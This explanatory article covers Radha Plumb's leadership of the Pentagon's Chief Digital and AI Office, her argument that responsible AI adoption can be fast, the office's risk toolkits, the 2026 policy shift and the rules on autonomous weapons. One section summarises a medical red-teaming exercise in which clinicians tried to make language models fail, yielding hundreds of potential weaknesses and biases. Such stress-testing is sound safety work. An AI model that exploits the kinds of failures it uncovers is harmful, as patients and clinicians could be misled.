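# Radha Plumb on responsible AI adoption at the US Department of Defense

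## Who is Radha Plumb, and what did her office do?

Radha Iyengar Plumb is an American economist who ran the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the US Department of Defense's central office for data and AI, from April 2024 to January 2025. Her best-known claim is that the military can adopt AI both quickly and responsibly, because people use tools they have reason to trust. The office is now called the Super Intelligence Office and ranks lower in the Pentagon's hierarchy than it did under her.

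### From policy evaluation to procurement

Plumb came to AI through statistics. She earned a bachelor's degree at MIT and a doctorate in economics at Princeton, according to *Radha Plumb*, a profile by Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania institute that later gave her a fellowship. Her academic research tested whether policies worked against violence ranging from terrorism to sexual assault. She taught at the London School of Economics as an assistant professor and studied health policy at Harvard early in her career. She also worked in Afghanistan as a civilian, measuring results for a team that advised the international force's commander on counterinsurgency.

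The Department of Defense's official biography, *Radha Iyengar Plumb*, gives dates for only two of her posts. She took up the AI job on 9 April 2024, and in 2014 and 2015 she was deputy chief of staff to the deputy secretary of energy, working on nuclear infrastructure and energy-sector security. She had earlier handled military personnel questions at the National Security Council. At the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the Pentagon, she was lead author of reports on open service by transgender troops and on security screening.

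Plumb then moved to Silicon Valley, where she was global head of policy analysis at Facebook. At Google, she directed research for trust and safety, the part of a technology company that deals with abuse and harm on its products. She returned to the Pentagon in 2021 as chief of staff to Kathleen Hicks, who was then deputy secretary of defense, the department's second-ranking official. Her last post before the CDAO was deputy under secretary for acquisition and sustainment, the number two job in the office that oversees procurement, logistics and maintenance.

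In a public interview in July 2024, Plumb explained to Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, how these jobs fitted together. In the transcript, CSIS's *AI Transformation at the DOD* (2024), she describes her whole working life as an effort to bring "data-driven decision making" into national security. Hicks's agenda of modernising the department's use of data drew her into digital work. The procurement post taught her that much of the government's own work lies in finding a way to buy military technology, she told Allen, while people interested in the field tend to look at the technology itself.

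Plumb's account of her career matches the record. She had never been an AI engineer, and she approached the military's use of AI largely as a matter of measurement and purchasing.

### Why the Pentagon created the office

By 2021 the department had several groups working on data and AI, each with its own chief and budget. Hicks judged that they had made progress but needed closer coordination, and that December she ordered a new post and office to provide it. Nextgov's *DOD to Hire First-Ever Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2021) described the job as supervising and integrating "disparate AI efforts". The office opened on 1 February 2022, with the department's chief information officer, John Sherman, as acting head. Craig Martell was its first permanent chief and Plumb its second.

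The CDAO fully replaced only one of the offices merged into it, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which had led the department's AI development since 2018. The Defense Digital Service, a small team of technologists whom Plumb likened to a SWAT team, continued under the CDAO's supervision. The chief data officer's staff moved to the CDAO, but a 2019 statute required the chief data officer to keep reporting through the chief information officer. The CDAO also took over Advana, a platform for analysing data from across the department, from the comptroller, who runs the department's finances. Hicks set out these arrangements in the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022).

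On paper, the new office had considerable powers. Its chief reported directly to the deputy secretary. The office had the right to access all of the department's data, sign contracts under authority inherited from the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, and hire under special rules. It could also ask other offices to waive regulations that hindered a digital project, and they had to reply by a deadline.

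On the same day, Hicks issued a second memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022), which set out what the CDAO would not control. The chief information officer kept networks, cloud computing and cybersecurity. The research and engineering office kept basic research and early prototypes, and the CDAO took charge only once a tool was ready for trial in operations. The acquisition office kept the lead in dealings with industry, and the personnel office kept training. The memorandum gave the CDAO the lead on policy for Responsible AI, the department's term for building, testing and using AI in line with its ethical principles, the law and operational needs.

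In November 2024, seven months into Plumb's tenure, the DoD Office of Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, found that her office, the CDAO, was late with its AI policy and with a plan for carrying out the department's AI adoption strategy. Other offices were unsure what the CDAO was responsible for, and the missing policy had caused confusion between the CDAO and the chief information officer. Part of the delay predates Plumb, but it still bears on her argument because the CDAO has to publish its rules before it can ask others to trust them.

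The office was limited more by its budget. The military services (the Army, Navy, Air Force and so on) recruit, train and equip the forces, and Plumb told Allen that they held most of the department's investment. By Allen's figures, the CDAO's budget request for 2025 included about $650 million for research and development, less than a tenth of one per cent of the more than $800 billion the department spends each year. Plumb called the sum for shared AI infrastructure "seed money". She expected the services to share the cost once they saw that the infrastructure was useful, which means she could persuade them to adopt AI but had little power to make them.

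### Enable, scale and speed

Plumb thought that new ideas in AI come mostly from private companies, whose investors far outspend the government. In her view, the department therefore had to make its data usable, give companies somewhere to test their products against that data, and buy the products that worked. She divided her office's share of this work into three categories.

"Enable" covered work that helps other parts of the department adopt AI, such as policy, buying strategies and common infrastructure. Her main example was SUNet, an unclassified computing environment where companies can try their software on department data under controlled conditions. Allen, who had served in the department, recalled how hard it used to be to give a private company's algorithm access to military data. Plumb also included the office's Responsible AI tools in this category. That work later produced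 the GenAI Toolkit, a set of questions and tests for people who plan to use generative AI, which produces text, images or code and includes the large language models behind chatbots.

"Scale" meant running platforms that the whole department uses, because buying and maintaining them centrally is cheaper. Advana, the largest, began as a financial management tool and grew to cover health, personnel, logistics and maintenance. Plumb said that its number of users had grown a hundredfold in two years and that demand had exceeded what its builders planned for. The figure is her own claim about her office's product, but it is consistent with her preparations to put the whole Advana contract out to new competition.

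"Speed" covered targeted spending on a few urgent problems, either to close a gap or to demonstrate that a tool worked. The leading case was command and control, the process by which commanders gather information, decide and direct forces. Commanders now receive far more data than they used to, from sensors on land, at sea, in the air and in space, and they expect to have less time to act on it. In Afghanistan, Plumb used to read numbers off one computer and type them into another. Her office worked on software to connect such systems, under the name Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control. In December 2023, before Plumb took over, Hicks declared a first version usable. As Plumb described it, Hicks's test was whether an operator could complete a mission with the software, not whether the display was impressive. A year later, Plumb set up the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell to run pilots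 of generative AI using a similar approach.

The three headings overlap. Plumb counted SUNet under "enable" and a very similar environment for training and deploying AI under "scale". She said she asked of every project why it had to happen in her office, and the headings are best read as an answer to that question. In her first 30 days she had each of her directors sort their work into things to prioritise, slow down or pause. She said "pause" rather than "kill" because another office might want to pick the work up later. In May 2024 she told an industry audience that the office had to "mature, institutionalize and sustain our gains", as Clark reported in *DOD's AI Chief Aims to Build on Long Strides* (2024).

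The CDAO gave some of its most practical help to the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US operations in a region or for a function (Indo-Pacific Command is one). It sent them small teams of data and AI specialists, which the commands would not normally have had on staff. The teams built tools for jobs such as tracking the flow of equipment and money. By July 2024 Plumb had extended the program for a year, but the department had not yet decided how to sustain it after that.

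### The five principles and the 2024 memorandum

Plumb's office applied five ethical principles for AI that the department had adopted in February 2020. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers, had spent 15 months drafting them. The principles cover both combat and office work. The Associated Press, in *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war* (2020), gave software that scans aerial images for targets as an example of what they govern. The table lists the principles, condensed from the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics*, and illustrates each one for that kind of software.

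| Principle | What the department commits to | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for the AI | An officer who orders a strike on a building that the software flagged answers for the order |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Developers check whether the software mistakes civilian trucks for military ones more often in some countries than in others |
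| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and auditors can examine its methods and data | An analyst can look up which images the developers trained it on |
| Reliable | Each system has defined uses, and testing covers those uses for as long as it is in service | Testers who approved the software over desert test it again before anyone uses it over forest |
| Governable | Staff can detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off | Operators shut the software down when it starts to flag ambulances |

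Some of the wording is loose. "Appropriate" judgment could mean a careful review of every image or a glance at a screen. A lot therefore depends on the CDAO, which Hicks had assigned to turn the principles into tests.

The principles still apply, though their meaning has shifted. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still treated them as the basis of Responsible AI in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October. The department's web page about them is now marked as part of a historical collection, but that does not repeal them. The more important change was the new AI strategy that the secretary of defense issued in January 2026. GAO reports that under this strategy, Responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Usage policies are the conditions that AI companies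 attach to their products. Removing these conditions does not contradict the 2020 principles, which concern the department's own conduct, but it does remove an outside check.

Officials told GAO that, in practice, projects do not always follow the guidelines closely, according to Eisner (2026) in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The office responsible for overseeing them had filled three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, as Oliverio reported in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026).

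The second set of rules came out while Plumb was in office. On 24 October 2024 President Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI, telling the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to make faster use of the most capable AI models. A companion framework set limits that were more specific than the five principles because they included outright bans, such as on using AI to remove human control over a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. For other high-impact uses, agencies had to assess the risks and test the system first.

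It is unclear whether the memorandum still binds anyone. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says Trump "eliminated" the Biden administration's "overreaching and harmful AI policies" as soon as he returned to office, but does not mention this memorandum. Such a broad statement suggests that the administration feels no duty to follow the memorandum, but does not establish that anyone formally revoked it.

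### After January 2025

Plumb left when the administration changed. She held two fellowships at the University of Pennsylvania, at Perry World House and at a Wharton School laboratory for accountable AI. On 14 July 2025 she joined IBM as vice president of "AI-first transformation". She took charge of IBM's effort to try AI tools on its own staff before selling them to clients. She compared it to the work of the Rapid Capabilities Cell, according to DefenseScoop's *Former Pentagon CDAO Radha Plumb takes AI transformation role at IBM*.

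Her old office went through several chiefs and lost many senior staff. In August 2025 the department placed it under the under secretary for research and engineering, which ended its direct line to the deputy secretary. Then came the new name. On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" wherever they would have written "artificial intelligence", and on 13 November the CDAO became the Super Intelligence Office (SIO). Its programs and contracts continue as before, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). ("Department of War" is the administration's own name for the Department of Defense, which only Congress can formally rename.)

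The order uses "superintelligence" for everything that federal law already counts as AI, including software that makes a simple prediction, and it leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts unchanged, according to the law firm Wiley Rein in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026). AI developers generally use the word for a system that surpasses human abilities, as Giella explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026). The new name is therefore no evidence that the office has superintelligent systems or new legal powers.

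The public can now find out less about the office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, found that the office's redesigned website named only two officials: its head, Cameron Stanley, and the principal deputy. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI software for command and control.

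## Why did she argue that responsible AI adoption can also be fast?

Between 2024 and 2026, Plumb argued in interviews, speeches and an article that AI adoption could be both fast and responsible. On 28 October 2024, while still in office, she opened a meeting of the AI Partnership for Defense in Reston, Virginia. The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had set up the partnership in 2020 so that the United States and friendly countries could share what they knew about military AI, from preparing data to putting Responsible AI into practice. It had 16 member nations, and the Reston meeting was its tenth and the first held in person. CDAO's *In-Person PfD on RAI Ignites Engagement* (2024) reports that Plumb called the partnership a practical way to realise AI's promise in keeping with shared values. She mostly used other occasions to explain why she thought responsibility need not slow adoption.

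### The choice she called false

Plumb argues that a military can adopt AI both quickly and responsibly, an idea she illustrates with the line "better brakes make faster trains". Her argument answers the objection that Responsible AI is slow and that a military which insists on it gives away its advantage. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* (2025), Plumb and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who directs Perry World House, called the choice between speed and responsibility a "false dichotomy" and said it made it harder to get from successful pilots to wide use.

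A driver with good brakes can go faster between stations than one with weak brakes, who has to go slowly enough to stop in time. Plumb explained the image in July 2026 on *The Savvy CIO*, Park Place Technologies' podcast for heads of corporate IT. She said checks on an AI system are how its owners know that it does what they want and nothing they don't want. They need to know that anyway for the system to be useful, so the checks should be part of building it.

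Her argument can be set out in four steps:

1. An AI tool gives a military no advantage until people use it.
2. Commanders and troops use only tools that they trust.
3. Testing a tool and setting clear limits on its use give them grounds for trust.
4. Safeguards therefore speed up adoption.

Plumb wanted fast adoption because rivals are adopting AI too. She and Horowitz argued that adoption will decide whether the American or the Chinese military wins the AI race. They expected China to subsidise its leading firms, steal intellectual property and use American technology to equip its forces.

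She had a more pragmatic reason for working with allies than the shared values she spoke of in Reston. At a Johns Hopkins University summit in April 2025, she described a world that runs DeepSeek's applications on Huawei's phones and networks, with American data mixed in with Chinese data. She said that would not favour the United States or its allies, according to Defense One's *‘All hands on deck' moment in the US-China AI race* (2025).

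### Responsible risk taking

Plumb expected some failures even with safeguards. In her July 2024 interview with Allen at CSIS, she said that the CDAO should give the rest of the department its "left and right limits" for generative AI. Soldiers use the phrase for the edges of the sector they may fire into. Units could run their own experiments within the limits without central direction. She called this "responsible risk taking" and added, "we want you to be uncomfortable, some of these things should fail." The CDAO would decide which risks nobody should take, and it later wrote such limits into its guidelines and guardrails for generative AI.

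She was equally relaxed about the "valley of death", the gap between a successful prototype and lasting funding, which defence companies usually call a scandal. She told Allen that some projects should die there, because the department cannot measure its success by whether every project survives.

Central limits can also save time for reasons that have little to do with trust. On the 2026 podcast, Plumb called "amorphous risk" the enemy of progress. She said people stop a project because it is "risky" without saying what could go wrong. She proposed defining the risk exactly, asking what would reduce it, and naming the executive who will answer for what remains. That executive can then approve the project or end it, and either way everyone moves on. This is arguably a better explanation than trust for why rules can speed things up, since it applies even to people who were never suspicious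 of the tool. But someone has to write the rules promptly, and in November 2024 the department's inspector general found that Plumb's own office was late with its AI policy.

### Where the argument holds

The argument from trust is strongest when people hesitate to use a tool because they cannot tell what it is doing. On the podcast, Plumb said the chief investment officer of a large bank had told her that the bank was keeping AI out of many investment decisions because it could not defend a decision without knowing what data went in and out. Better records might well lead the bank to use AI sooner. This is Plumb's account of one conversation, and it concerns a bank rather than the Defense Department, but it fits her reasoning.

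But when she explains what slows military AI, she mostly talks about data, computing power and purchasing. She told Allen that generative AI especially needed so much computing power and energy that her office was working out what to ask for in future budgets. In April 2025 she said that the government was too slow at buying technology and had no good models for scaling it up. Even a program that a commander trusts completely may have to wait two years for funding.

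Testing can help with some of this. Plumb's staff worked with the Pentagon's independent testing office so that the office could use records from early trials when it reviewed a system. If reviewers can reuse a test, the developer does not have to run it again. But test records don't help developers get computer chips, and they don't help much with a contract that is stuck for other reasons.

Two of the four steps also need qualifying. People sometimes use tools without good grounds for trusting them. Plumb acknowledged this in April 2025, when she warned against both unchecked AI and regulation so heavy that use of the technology "goes underground". People who use a chatbot in secret have evidently not waited for the department to vouch for it. Safeguards may still be worth having because they make existing use safer, but that is a different benefit from speed.

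The other weak point is testing. Engineers know how to measure the accuracy of conventional statistical software, but Plumb said in 2026 that there is no established way to test large language models for accuracy or precision "in the same ways we're used to". She recommended transparency as a partial substitute: restricting the data that a model may use for a regulated decision, recording what it draws on, and stating which results will trigger an action. An auditor could then learn a good deal about how a system reached its answer, but a commander still wouldn't know how often the answer will be wrong.

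Some safeguards are meant to stop something, such as the ban on removing human control over nuclear decisions in the framework that accompanied Biden's memorandum. The reason for that ban is not that it gets AI into nuclear command faster. Plumb accepts that such cases exist. She said on the podcast that some decisions need a human reviewer by law, and that organisations should not try to "solve away" that requirement with technology. So her claim that the choice between responsibility and speed is false holds for many safeguards, but for some the choice is real and the department should accept the loss of speed.

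Plumb's best evidence that responsible adoption can be fast is the command-and-control software that Hicks declared usable in December 2023. The team sat software engineers and data scientists beside military operators and tested on a 90-day cycle. Plumb told Allen that the team did in 12 months what typically takes the department years. In the 2025 article, she and Horowitz put the time at 18 months, with worldwide deployment six months after that. On either figure, the project shows that a team can test often with users and still deliver quickly.

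The example does not show that the testing caused the speed. The project also had close attention from senior leaders, which most Pentagon software lacks, and neither account compares it with a similar project run under lighter or heavier checks. The tests Plumb described were mainly about whether operators could do their jobs with the software. The example is therefore good evidence for involving users early, but much weaker evidence about ethical limits, which critics of Responsible AI usually have in mind when they call it slow.

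### The department's 2026 strategy

In January 2026 the department took the opposing view when Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, issued a new AI strategy (Department of War, 2026). The strategy was one of three related memoranda dated 9 January, and Hegseth followed them with a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026).

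Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He accepted the trade-off that Plumb denied, and chose speed.

His reasons were that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that private companies are improving their models very fast. He wanted troops to have the newest models within 30 days of public release, instead of ones that are "months or years old". He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with security approvals, contracting and hiring rules, and obstacles to sharing data. A new board would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not in statute.

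Hegseth also redefined Responsible AI, under a heading about replacing "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism". He banned models with ideological "tuning", saying it interferes with truthful answers. He gave the acquisition office 180 days to add the words "any lawful use" to AI contracts, in order to remove suppliers' restrictions. The CDAO had to bring all existing AI guidance into line. Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* that Hegseth said in his speech that Responsible AI now meant "objectively truthful" systems, used securely and within the law, and that the days of "equitable AI" were gone. The department's 2020 "equitable" principle concerns unintended bias, which can be a technical fault.

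In the strategy, Hegseth listed testing and certification as blockers. He dealt with Responsible AI separately, keeping the term but changing its content, so Defense One (2026) went slightly beyond the text in reading the strategy as counting Responsible AI and ethics among the blockers. The difference may matter little to a program manager, since much of what Plumb meant by Responsible AI was testing.

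Plumb and Hegseth differ less than their rhetoric suggests. Both rely on private companies for new ideas, and both want operators to try tools early and report back quickly. Hegseth, for example, called for gathering users' feedback "within days not years". They disagree about whether testing and approval speed adoption or slow it, and Hegseth offered no more evidence on this than Plumb did. He did not estimate how long testing delays a typical project, or how much harm imperfect alignment might cause. He did order the CDAO to measure how much people use each system and how it affects their missions. If troops avoid hastily tested tools, those figures could eventually support Plumb's argument.

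A dispute over suppliers' restrictions soon followed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted the military to promise not to use Claude in weapons that pick and fire on targets without human input, or to spy on Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a "supply chain risk", which shut it out of defence contracts, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Anthropic has challenged the designation. Plumb's argument cannot settle this dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which uses to allow, not about how to make people comfortable with them. The Pentagon's response was also slow. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Cameron Stanley, the CDAO's chief, said it would take more than a month even to begin moving off the Anthropic products then in use in operations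 in Iran.

### Her views since leaving office

Plumb has maintained this position in public, but since July 2025 she has spoken as an IBM executive. When she took the job, she told DefenseScoop that she wanted to "team AI with the humans" rather than replace them. She also saw an opportunity for IBM to sell the government what worked inside the company, in areas such as supply chains, logistics and contracting.

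Plumb and Horowitz published their article five weeks after she started at IBM. They said, for example, that AI could write contracts in hours, a task that now takes weeks. The author note lists Plumb's university fellowships and her Pentagon post but omits IBM. Readers should have been told about her IBM job, though the products the article praises by name are from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and she had been making the same case in government.

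In the article, Plumb and Horowitz mainly criticised the decision to place the CDAO under the research and engineering office. They argued that the move would signal to the military that AI "isn't ready for prime time" and would add new layers of bureaucracy. In May 2026 Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the reorganisation had instead let the office "move much more quickly". Mapes had an obvious interest in saying so, and Plumb had an interest in the standing of an office she used to run.

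Plumb and Horowitz were more optimistic about safeguards than events have justified. They wrote that the Trump administration had embraced the Pentagon's guardrails, including human oversight, and that people who delay AI because they worry about its military use misunderstand those guardrails. In his memorandum five months later, Hegseth did not repeal human oversight, but he did not mention it in the unclassified text either. He also told the CDAO to revise any guidance that conflicted with his new directives.

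At a Fortune summit in October 2025, Plumb again described the clumsy data handling she remembered from Afghanistan. She said analysts still had to "swivel-chair" between computers and paste what they found into slides, so commanders made decisions with an incomplete picture. She also said AI had already helped the Pentagon buy and deliver things faster, according to *Fail fast, fight smarter* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), which gives no figures for this.

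Her 2026 interviews are more about organisation than about trust. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, summarises one of them, on IBM's aim to save $4.5 billion a year by redesigning how its staff and AI work together. Her formula there is "Eliminate. Simplify. Automate." The order matters because automating an unnecessary step wastes money. On *The Savvy CIO*, she criticised the belief that a company can "sprinkle some AI magic" on a muddled process and get measurable results. The sponsor, Park Place Technologies, used the remark for the headline of its press release, *CIOs Need to Know that ‘AI Magic’ Is Not the Answer* (2026). Her example was an AI agent that compares IBM's budget forecasts with its actual spending. Before it could work, the finance staff had to standardise their reports and decide how big a gap needed attention.

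She applies the same reasoning to security. She talks to IBM's head of information security first, so that the two teams can fix problems during development and argue at the end only about the few that remain. Many teams instead build a tool and then hope its value will persuade the security staff. In her experience, this leads to a slow argument between an executive who wants the benefit and another who would carry the risk.

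This is a more practical version of the argument from trust, and in some ways a more convincing one, because it identifies what takes up the time. She now has to satisfy auditors and security chiefs rather than commanders and troops. She also has a commercial interest. When she recommended software that tracks what a model is doing, she named IBM's own product, watsonx.governance, though she added that there are others.

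## How did her office check AI tools for risk?

Under Plumb, the CDAO checked generative AI mainly with the GenAI Toolkit, which project teams worked through themselves. Much of its design came from the Responsible AI Toolkit, which the office released in November 2023, before Plumb's tenure, when Craig Martell was its chief. Her staff adapted that toolkit to generative AI a year later. A separate, binding rule, Directive 3000.09, covers autonomous weapons and deals with human judgment over the use of force.

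### From a memorandum to a toolkit

When Plumb spoke to Allen in July 2024, Task Force Lima, the CDAO's group on generative AI, was finishing its recommendations to her. According to the CSIS transcript, she told him she wanted the recommendations partly to work out which "guidelines and guardrails" the department needed as it began to test the technology. The memorandum that took this name advised the department's services, commands and agencies on dealing with the risks of generative AI early, and left them room to make their own rules. The U.S. Marine Corps, for example, wrote its own guidance and used the risks identified in the memorandum to define which systems it covers.

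The CDAO wrote the GenAI Toolkit to give program managers more detail than a general warning about risk, including which tests to run, and made it public on 11 December 2024. According to the CDAO's *GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo* (2024), the new toolkit kept the structure and much of the content of the 2023 version, with some new or changed questions and 33 extra tools for the particular risks of generative AI. In the announcement, Plumb repeated her argument from trust and said that "translating our rules into a tool kit" would help the department deploy the new tools rapidly.

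The 2023 toolkit drew on worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, and on the risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. It listed more than 70 tools, most of them free and open-source, according to the CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. The list was not an endorsement, and staff still needed the usual approval before installing any of the tools.

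The guide to the 2023 version of the Department of Defense's *Responsible AI Toolkit* shows how a principle can be turned into a test. Under the "governable" principle, staff must be able to detect unintended consequences. For software that finds and tracks objects in images, the guide recommends tools that estimate the model's uncertainty and flag inputs unlike its training data. An operator can then treat uncertain identifications differently from more certain ones. The guide acknowledges that this covers only part of the principle, and the model can still be wrong when its estimated uncertainty is low.

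### The seven stages, with an invented example

The toolkit covers seven stages of a project: intake, ideation, assessment, development or acquisition, testing, integration and deployment, and use, which ends with retirement. A team can start using it at any point, though the CDAO recommended starting at the beginning and returning to it throughout the project.

Suppose an Army helicopter unit wants a chatbot to summarise maintenance records, so that a mechanic can see an aircraft's history without reading hundreds of entries. (The unit, the chatbot and all the numbers here are invented.) The team starts with a questionnaire on suitability, feasibility and advisability, which helps it decide whether generative AI is the right technology.

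Suitability is whether the technology fits the task. A language model is a reasonable choice for condensing free text, but a database query is better for counting how often mechanics have replaced a pump. Feasibility is whether the records are digital and whether the unit has a network on which it is allowed to process them. Advisability is whether to go ahead even if the tool would work. Mechanics can recover from a bad summary if they can still open the original entries, but if the summary replaces those entries, the team might reasonably decide not to proceed.

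If the team goes ahead, the stages might look like this:

1. Intake: the team writes down what the chatbot is for, who will use it, and which laws and policies apply.
2. Ideation: mechanics and engineers work out what could go wrong. They record, for instance, that the chatbot may leave out a fault that keeps coming back.
3. Assessment: the team turns that worry into a measurement. It collects 500 old files with a known recurring fault and decides that the summary must mention the fault in at least 495.
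4. Development or acquisition: the team buys a model and has the supplier link every sentence of a summary to the entry behind it.
5. Testing: testers run the 500 files. The chatbot catches the fault in 470, so it goes back to the supplier.
6. Integration and deployment: after a second, successful test, one squadron tries the chatbot on its real network, and its mechanics learn when to open the original entries.
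7. Use: the unit repeats the test whenever the supplier updates the model or a new type of helicopter arrives. It retires the chatbot if the score drops and nobody can fix it.

The toolkit's developers call a worry like the one about the recurring fault a "statement of concern", a short factual description of a risk or an opportunity. The team carries a list of these statements from stage to stage, so that a problem noticed in the second month still has a test attached to it in the tenth. This is probably the most useful idea in the toolkit, because large projects often lose track of early warnings when staff change, and a written list takes little effort to keep.

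Teams can use the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR) to identify concerns. It sorts sources of risk into six categories: social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability. For example, a missed fault is a technological risk, while mechanics ceasing to read the original entries is an operational one. The guide also covers how risks can make each other worse. If the squadron is short of mechanics, they will rely more on the summaries, which makes every omission more dangerous. The CDAO planned to work with NIST in 2024 to develop the guide into a full risk framework for the department.

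Each item in the toolkit also has a chart showing who does the work, who is accountable for it, who supports it, who gives advice and who only needs to be informed. In the example, a test specialist runs the 500 files, the program manager is accountable for the pass mark, and an experienced mechanic advises on what counts as a recurring fault. The program manager can see whose job something is without having to chase experts. The toolkit also allows for teams of one or two, but the system works less well for them because the same person may set the pass mark, build the tool and grade it.

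### Who could stop a project

The toolkit gave nobody the power to stop a project. The Department of Defense's guide to the 2023 version calls it "a voluntary document and process" without legal or policy authority, and the CDAO described the GenAI Toolkit as a technical resource. Some questions carry the label "gate", which means the team is advised, but not required, to deal with them before the next stage. Projects often have to define for themselves what passing a gate means. This is sensible because a helicopter unit knows more about helicopters than the CDAO does, but it also means that a team in a hurry can set itself an easy test. The developers promised a later tool to clarify who is accountable for setting and passing the gates.

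The officials who could block a project worked outside her office. A program's leadership could cancel it, lawyers could object in a legal review, and security officials could refuse an "authority to operate", the permission that software needs before it runs on a department network. The toolkit's developers expected its paperwork to help in such reviews, and they advertised it partly as a way for projects to defend their decisions and show quickly that they had been careful. Good records help reviewers, but a team that fills in the toolkit to get through a review has a reason to favor concerns it has already solved, so reviewers need enough time and expertise to look for the others.

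It is unclear how many teams still use either toolkit. In April 2025 FedTech (2025), a trade magazine for government technology staff, reported that the original was influencing AI adoption across the federal government and recommended that readers return to it. Nine months later Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring its AI guidance into line with his strategy, which could mean anything from light editing to withdrawal. Outsiders have trouble finding out which, and Vincent reported in November 2026 that experts were urging the renamed office to publish the kind of information the CDAO used to provide. Officials had told GAO that projects do not always follow the department's guidelines closely, so use of a voluntary toolkit was probably uneven.

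### Red-teaming medical chatbots

The CDAO also ran its own tests. On 2 January 2025, in Plumb's last weeks in office, the department announced the results of a military medical red-teaming exercise, in which people tried to make AI models fail. The CDAO ran it with Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organises such tests with large groups of people. More than 200 volunteers took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the services. They tested three well-known language models on summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions as an advisory chatbot, using fictional patients.

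The participants reported over 800 findings of possible weaknesses and biases. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’*) that some of the biases related to demographics and could affect the military's healthcare system, but would not say much more. The organisers hid the identities of the three models to prevent bias during the evaluation.

The 800 findings don't show how often the models fail, because that also depends on how many answers the participants examined. If they examined 4,000 answers, 800 findings would mean a problem in one answer out of five, but if they examined 80,000, it would be one in a hundred. (Both totals are made up.) Even the true total would not show how often a doctor would meet a problem on an ordinary day, because the participants were trying to find problems. Several of them may also have found the same flaw. And the 800 are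 *potential* weaknesses, which could range from an awkward phrase to a dangerous dose.

The exercise was better suited to finding the kinds of mistakes the models make. Clinicians notice errors that a software engineer would miss, and 200 of them will try things that a small test team would not think of. The CDAO planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets, standard sets of test cases that the department could use to compare future products. These could produce a failure rate, since every model would be tested on the same cases. They would also outlast the three models in the exercise, which newer ones have long since overtaken. An office can rerun a benchmark in an afternoon whenever a company releases a model, while assembling 200 clinicians each time would be impractical.

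The office was also writing a playbook so that other parts of the department could run similar exercises. Officials said that if the two medical uses came under Biden's October 2024 memorandum once in service, they would follow its required risk practices. The Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) includes continued monitoring of high-impact uses among these practices. Agencies could not simply choose to skip them, as they could with the toolkit.

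### The rule on human judgment

The Department of Defense has had a binding policy for weapons, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, since 2012 and updated it in January 2023. The directive covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further action by an operator once switched on, and semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. It requires designers to leave commanders and operators room for "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force.

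That wording does not require a person to approve each shot. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, complained that Pentagon officials and foreign leaders often cite a requirement for a "human in the loop" that does not exist in US policy. A ship's captain who switches a gun to automatic against incoming missiles has exercised judgment about the use of force, even though the gun then selects the targets. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, interprets the standard somewhat more strictly, saying that in practice commanders and operators must remain able to understand the system, intervene and override it. The two interpretations are compatible if the captain can switch the gun off in time.

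The difficulty is the word "appropriate". The sentence containing it did not change in the update, according to an annotated text of the directive published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity to clear up an ambiguity. The department argues that one fixed level of control would not suit both a missile interceptor, which has seconds to act, and a drone that can circle for hours. That is a fair point, but it leaves outsiders with little to hold the department to in any particular case.

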